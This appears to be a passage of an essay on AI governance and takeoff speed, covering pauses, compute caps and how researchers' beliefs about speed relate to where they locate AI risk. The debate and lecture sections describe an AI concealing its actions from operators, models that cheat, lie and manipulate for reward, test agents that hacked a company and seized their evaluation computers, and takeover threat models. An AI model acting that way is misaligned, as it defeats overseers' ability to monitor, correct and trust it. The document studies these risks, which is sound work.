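The embedded evaluators come closest to real coordination. Anthropic committed to them first and OpenAI followed. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them. He thinks people underestimate these effects. They are probably strongest for practices that barely slow a company down. Letting in evaluators may embarrass a company, but stopping a training run gives its rivals a chance to overtake it.

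Even this commitment has weakened in practice. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received everything an employee would see, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who can't see the most valuable research may be unable to tell whether that research has slowed.

Holding back may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a disaster. They might react differently to a year-long delay.

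AI companies can't easily turn their separate decisions into an agreement, because competitors who agree to slow development may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. So although each company can act quickly on its own, they may have to wait for government, which is slower, before they can act together.

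### Deciding in advance

A legislature can move more slowly than AI research if it passes a law before the danger arrives and specifies what will trigger the law's requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The Commission can change that threshold without a new Act.

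Setting a trigger for action in advance shortens the response from years to months or less, but lawmakers have to choose the trigger before they know exactly which harms they want to prevent. This is another example of Collingridge's dilemma. A limit on the computation used in training, for example, can miss models that improve by spending longer on each answer.

A company can also satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's AI law that is separate from its main safety policy. He doubts that mandatory risk reports would reveal much about a developer that wanted to game them.

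The proposed waiting period is one of the better triggers because it automatically slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress. Suppose a company needs 12 months of research to produce each new generation of AI, and can do no useful research during a three-month wait between generations. Each generation then takes 15 months instead of 12. If AI later cuts the research to one month, each generation takes four months instead of one. However fast the research becomes, the company can't produce more than four generations a year.

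In practice the effect would be smaller, because older models and human staff could keep working during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly" better models, a company could avoid it by splitting a large improvement into smaller ones.

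Anthropic's own measures would do less. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if a company kept to it throughout a takeoff. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the model starts training later but can use better methods.

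Two extra months would let evaluators study a new model, but wouldn't give Congress time to pass a law in response to what they found. New York's governor took six months to sign a bill that the legislature had already passed.

### Faster government

Governments could also use AI to decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could provide new tools for coordination and competent government. It could summarise public comments, compare drafts of a law, or look for loopholes within a day.

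How much AI can speed up an institution's decisions depends on the steps it can't speed up. Suppose a law takes 60 months, of which 24 are research and drafting and 36 are negotiation, hearings and votes. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, they take 2.4 months and the whole process takes 38.4, so the law arrives about 1.6 times as fast. Even if research and drafting took no time, the law would still take 36 months.

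Some of the remaining delay is useful. As Amodei says, governments have grave powers that they usually shouldn't use hastily. In an emergency, a legislature could delegate more decisions to an agency, but the agency might then depend on the companies it regulates for both AI and information. A company could also use a new model internally for months before officials had access to it.

Regulators of other technologies may gain more. Amodei estimates that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some tests. Officials could then use the simulations as soon as they worked, instead of spending years debating whether to allow them.

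### Slowing development

The alternative is to slow AI down enough for institutions to keep up. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

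The main disagreement is about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is at least as long as his usual estimate of that lead. If the United States slowed by a year and China didn't, the lead could disappear.

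That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without a leader to follow. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than it looks because catching up is easier than going ahead. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which could lengthen the lead. Both points make a slowdown of some months more plausible, but they give much less support to one lasting many years.

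A slowdown also requires a decision about what to limit. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than use Amodei's capability thresholds. With thresholds, officials have to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for its next model, and Lifland expects these judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. Inspectors could enforce a cap by measuring how companies use their chips, which is difficult but doesn't require agreement on what is safe. But a cap would also restrict harmless research, and companies could still speed up by finding more efficient methods.

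### Whether a fast takeoff is a failure to coordinate

If every leading developer would prefer a slower takeoff but none will slow down alone, the takeoff is fast partly because they have failed to coordinate. The 1,386 employees describe much the same situation. In Gan's model, too, a common rule makes the takeoff nearly four times as long. Someone with a coordination-centred view can therefore grant that a fast takeoff would cut competition short and still answer the dependence argument, because competition may have made the takeoff fast.

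This answer works for takeoffs that need new training runs, large data centres and months of research, because developers can delay these and inspectors can find them. It fails if one discovery would let a system improve itself within days on computers its developer already has. Nobody could negotiate a slowdown after such a discovery. Developers would need to have agreed beforehand to avoid the research that led to it, perhaps without knowing which research that was.

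It also assumes they all want to go slower. A developer that would race even if every rival stopped doesn't face a coordination problem, so assurances about its rivals wouldn't slow it down. It would have to be compelled, which again requires a government that can act in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want common limits, but neither wants development to stop, and they haven't agreed on what to limit.

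Governments disagree as well. In 2025 some American politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without passing federal rules to replace it. Amodei opposes this and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A slower takeoff would give the two sides longer to argue, but it wouldn't by itself produce a majority for either. The EU agreed on a law and still needed more than five years to begin enforcing the part most relevant here.

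An agreement to slow down would therefore probably have to come while the takeoff still looked slow. At that stage, governments would know the least about which capabilities to limit, and a developer that expected to win would have the most reason to wait for better evidence.

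## Whether beliefs about takeoff speed predict where people locate the danger

People who expect a fast takeoff would naturally fear technical failure, and people who expect a slow one would naturally fear failed coordination. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reasons that in a fast takeoff, researchers must have solved alignment beforehand, but whoever has the first AI controls the whole process and doesn't need to lobby a government. In a slow takeoff, the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states, and nobody controls it. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on influencing governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

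That is advice about what to work on. People could follow it and still think misaligned AI was the main danger, for instance because they expected companies to neglect safety research unless a government required it. There is little evidence on whether people's beliefs about takeoff speed and their beliefs about the main danger are correlated.

### What eight authors have written

The table compares what eight authors have written about takeoff speed, the number of actors and the main source of danger. The last column applies the simple version of the hypothesis, which links a fast takeoff to technical failure and a slow one to coordination failure.

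| Author and date | Speed expected | Actors expected | Main source of danger | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Slow takeoff improbable | One project if takeoff is fast; one or several if it takes months or years | A superintelligence's motivations | Yes |
| Christiano, 2018–2019 | Probably gradual | Many companies and states | AI that pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want | No |
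| Dafoe, 2019, with Zwetsloot | None assumed | Several firms or states | Structure, which analysts should consider alongside accident and misuse | Unclear |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Fast | One project far ahead | Nobody can align the system | Yes |
| Critch, 2021 | Either | Several companies, states or AI systems | Competition between them | Speed makes no difference |
| Critch, 2024 | Mostly gradual | Many companies | An automated economy (50 percent), ahead of losing control of an early AGI (35 percent) | Yes |
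| Hendrycks, 2025, with Schmidt and Wang | Fast enough for a lead to become decisive | Rival states | Domination by a rival, or loss of control | Unclear |
| Kulveit, 2025, with colleagues | Gradual, for the sake of argument | Many institutions | Institutions that no longer need people | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo, 2025, with colleagues | Fast | An American and a Chinese company, with other companies behind | Misaligned AI, and a refusal to stop and repair it | Partly |
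| Christiano, 2026 | Possibly very fast | Several developers and billions of AI agents | AI that wants high scores and cheats to get them | Yes |

Only five of the eight clearly say both how fast they expect takeoff to be and what they fear most. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Critch (as of 2024) fit the hypothesis, while Kokotajlo and Christiano (in his early writing) don't fit it well. Five people are too few to establish a correlation, especially since these five became prominent partly by defending distinctive positions. A random sample of researchers would probably include more people with mixed views.

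Kokotajlo is the best counterexample among those who expect a fast takeoff. By November 2026 his baseline put the intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Yet he spends much of his time on how governments could agree to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now wants the United States to regulate its companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow China too. He also suggests making companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he discusses how the plan would deal with loss of control, concentration of power and war between great powers.

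His interest in treaties doesn't prove that he blames competition, because a treaty is also a sensible response to a technical problem that needs more time. Dario Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026 doesn't prove that he blames competition either. He made it because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer. He said a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks worse, which is a weaker claim than saying the race causes them.

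Some people locate the danger in several places at once. In a discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture said he was pessimistic because developers are racing, alignment is hard in ways that people handle badly, and there isn't much time. Each of these problems makes the others worse. A survey that asked Alfour to pick one cause would miss most of his view.

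### The debate of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed strongly about takeoff speed and argued about it for months in 2021, but both thought the main threat was AI that nobody had managed to align. This suggests that beliefs about speed don't largely determine where people see the danger.

Christiano's central argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. That AI would already speed up research, so the acceleration would start earlier and build up. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that they have a proportionate effect on the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, but it was useless as a source of power.

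They spent a good deal of time on chimpanzees. Humans have brains much like those of chimpanzees but have had an incomparably larger effect on the world. Alexander offers a deliberately forced calculation of how long a similar jump might take in AI. About 7 million years of evolution separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of about 500 million years since complex animals became widespread. AI research was about 66 years old at the time of the debate, so the same fraction of its history is

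66 × 7/500 ≈ 0.9 years

An AI comparable to a chimpanzee could hardly double the world economy. If AI took only a year to get from that level to human level, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily have missed a small change that would have made them much better at it, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump once it sets one up, but few real companies would make that mistake. Yudkowsky answered that we can still learn something about intelligence from human evolution, since a modest change in design let one species master nuclear physics, metallurgy and much else that evolution had never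 prepared it for.

Christiano's reply is a good reason not to rely on the analogy, but it doesn't support expecting smooth AI progress. That expectation depends on his argument that companies would find useful changes early.

The part of the debate most relevant to coordination concerned concealment. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It behaves well because it would probably get caught otherwise, and Yudkowsky expected its operators to be pleased that it avoided things they disliked. A slightly better AI that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason to wait, so behaviour may change suddenly even if abilities have grown smoothly.

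Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if the first group were alarmed and stopped. He expected that they would try to align the system and fail, and then somebody else would go ahead anyway. So even his account includes a failure of coordination, though he gives it a secondary role because he thinks the first group would fail however long the others waited.

He also doubted that governments could make good use of a warning. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he noted, rich countries let their regulators work at their usual slow pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories once most of their own people had vaccines. He added that this point was not specifically about takeoff speed. Someone could accept it and still expect a slow takeoff, and would then have a strong reason to worry about institutions.

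The two men were also closer on speed than their reputations suggest. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. With that much uncertainty, it would be odd for his whole account of the danger to depend on a slow takeoff.

### Christiano's lectures of 2026

Another way to test the hypothesis is to follow one person whose expectations about AI progress have changed. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. By November 2026 he thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He admitted that the most obvious mistake in his past forecasts was expecting AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

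Christiano set out his current view in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI risk that Geoffrey Hinton co-founded. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that this estimate was subjective and that no model or set of past cases could supply it.

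He had changed his mind about speed because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and because October brought a surge of results in mathematics that he thought surpassed the previous decade's. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks something similar could happen in machine learning, though he called that field messier and more dependent on computing power. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

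Most of these forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, not how long a takeoff will last. Christiano had always expected an intelligence explosion, even as part of a slow takeoff, and *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him calling one very likely. But superintelligence within a year would probably count as fast by his 2018 test. If it arrived in 2027 and world output doubled in the following year, there would hardly have been time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff could still count as slow if the economy took several years to respond.

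Paul Christiano's explanation of the danger has barely changed. In 2019 he described AI systems that pursued measurable stand-ins for what people wanted. In February 2023 he gave a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In October 2026 he told reporters, "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create," according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. In the lectures he argued that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

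Christiano's main example was an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents being tested hacked the AI company Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their evaluation. He thinks this followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, this locates the danger mainly in accidents rather than structure.

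Christiano now sees coordination as more urgent. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have better security, governance and ways to assess risk, and he devoted the third lecture to measures ranging from shared safety standards to international agreements. On Alexander's reasoning, someone who comes to expect a faster takeoff should put less effort into policy. Christiano has understandably done the opposite. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is looking for a way to align AI if current methods fail, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50. If alignment is far from solved and powerful AI may be a year away, the obvious way to get more time is to persuade everyone to slow down.

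In the lectures, competition is mostly an obstacle to doing this. People who don't use AI would be at a disadvantage against those who do, and AI systems might disrupt attempts to agree on shutting them down. In an interview with Patel the same month, Christiano worried that thieves might steal a dangerous model that its developer had held back. The developer would then be in a close race with someone less able to proceed safely, as Mowshowitz explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In 2023, by contrast, Christiano described continuing economic and military competition as part of his typical picture of the future, even when asked what a good future would look like.

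Mowshowitz finds the picture remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing, and the written record from 2019 onwards supports Mowshowitz. This is evidence against the idea that beliefs about takeoff speed determine beliefs about the cause of the danger, but it comes from only one person, and Christiano already blamed misalignment when he expected a slow takeoff. A stronger test would follow someone who had mainly blamed competition and then came to expect a fast takeoff.

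### What surveys have asked

The closest thing to suitable survey data comes from Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied. On average, respondents assigned about half the probability of a catastrophe to three scenarios: a single system that rapidly overtakes everyone else, and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. They assigned the rest to war, misuse and other possibilities.

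The survey can't test the hypothesis, because its scenarios combine speed with cause. Giving a high probability to the single-system scenario means endorsing a fast takeoff, a single winner and a misaligned AI. A researcher who expects a fast takeoff but sees competition as the main danger can't express that view through this scenario. The two Christiano scenarios instead combine gradual progress with misalignment that causes much of the damage.

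No published survey seems to report how individual researchers' expectations about takeoff speed correlate with the kind of failure they fear. Adding a question about speed to the 2021 survey would have helped only a little. With 75 respondents, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of about 0.32, but could easily have missed a weaker one. The 60 people who did not reply might also have had different views.

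### Other explanations for a correlation

Even if a survey found that people who expect a fast takeoff mostly blame technical failure, their beliefs about the difficulty of alignment might explain the whole result. In the invented example below, 100 researchers answer three questions. Whatever speed they expect, 90 percent of those who think alignment is very hard blame technical failure, compared with 20 percent of those who think it is manageable.

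| View of alignment | Expect fast takeoff and blame technical failure | Expect slow takeoff and blame technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Manageable | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Everyone | 38 of 50 (76%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Within either group, expected takeoff speed makes no difference to where people locate the danger. The bottom row shows a strong correlation only because people who think alignment is very hard also tend to expect a fast takeoff.

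If Yudkowsky believes that people would fail to solve alignment even after a ten-year pause, changing his mind about takeoff speed shouldn't make him blame competition. For other people, speed and difficulty are harder to separate, because a fast takeoff removes the chance to learn from weaker systems and so makes alignment harder. Their beliefs about speed would then affect where they see the danger, but only by changing how hard they think alignment will be.

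Professional training is a less convincing explanation. It would lead computer scientists to see technical problems and political scientists to see political ones. Dafoe, a political scientist, fits this pattern, but Critch, an AI researcher, has done as much as anyone to direct attention to competition. Stephen Casper, whose background is in machine learning, is another exception. In an interview with Liron Shapira in June 2026, he was relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence and expected a few companies with very powerful AI to enfeeble the public. He would even prefer less research on alignment. But Casper also doubts that intelligence can rise very far above the human level, which gives him little reason to fear that one system will suddenly overpower everyone. His views therefore fit the original hypothesis quite well.

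Training might also influence beliefs about speed directly. Someone who has watched a ministry take five years to replace its computers may find it hard to imagine AI transforming the economy in one year, while someone at an AI company who has seen last year's hardest tests become easy may struggle to picture a slower change.

The choice of research topic probably distorts the table of authors more than either of these. People often write about a danger because others neglect it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for example, never claimed that structure was the largest risk. A researcher could put 60 percent of the danger in misalignment and 20 percent in competition, but spend her career on competition because far fewer people study it. Her publications would then mislead readers about her beliefs. Critch's 2024 forecast is unusually helpful because he gave a probability for each danger.

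### Data that would test the hypothesis

A useful survey would ask each person, in separate questions, when AI will reach human level and how long it will then take to go far beyond it. It would also ask how many developers or states will be comparably strong, since Critch's argument depends much more on that number than on speed.

Respondents would then divide 100 points among the causes of an AI catastrophe twice, first assuming a takeoff lasting six months and then one lasting ten years. If a researcher gave competition 20 points in the fast case and 60 in the slow one, speed would matter to her reasoning. Differences in training or research topic couldn't produce that change, because the same person would have given both answers. If every respondent gave competition the same score both times, any correlation across the group would have to come from differences between people.

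The survey could separate speed from the difficulty of alignment by asking how likely a careful team would be to solve alignment in ten years, and how likely in six months. It would also need to let people assign points to combinations of causes. In *AI 2027*, a committee under pressure from a rival keeps using a misaligned AI. Someone who thought this was the most likely kind of disaster could not honestly assign all 100 points to either the AI or the rivalry.

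Over a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR's report led many people to expect much faster progress. Surveying the same researchers in September and again in December could have shown whether those who changed their minds about speed also changed their minds about where the danger lies.
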